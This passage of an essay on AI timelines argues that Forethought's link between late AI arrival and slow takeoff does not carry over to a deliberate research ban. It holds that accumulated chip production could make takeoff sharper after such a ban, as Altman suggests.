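Forethought's reasoning also doesn't show that delaying AI on purpose would slow the takeoff. If AI research takes until 2045 because it is hard, takeoff will probably be slow for the same reason. But a government ban on that research until 2045 wouldn't make it any harder, and if chip production continued, developers would have far more computing power when they resumed. So Altman could be right that a deliberate delay makes takeoff sharper, even if Forethought is right that AI that arrives late will usually take off slowly.
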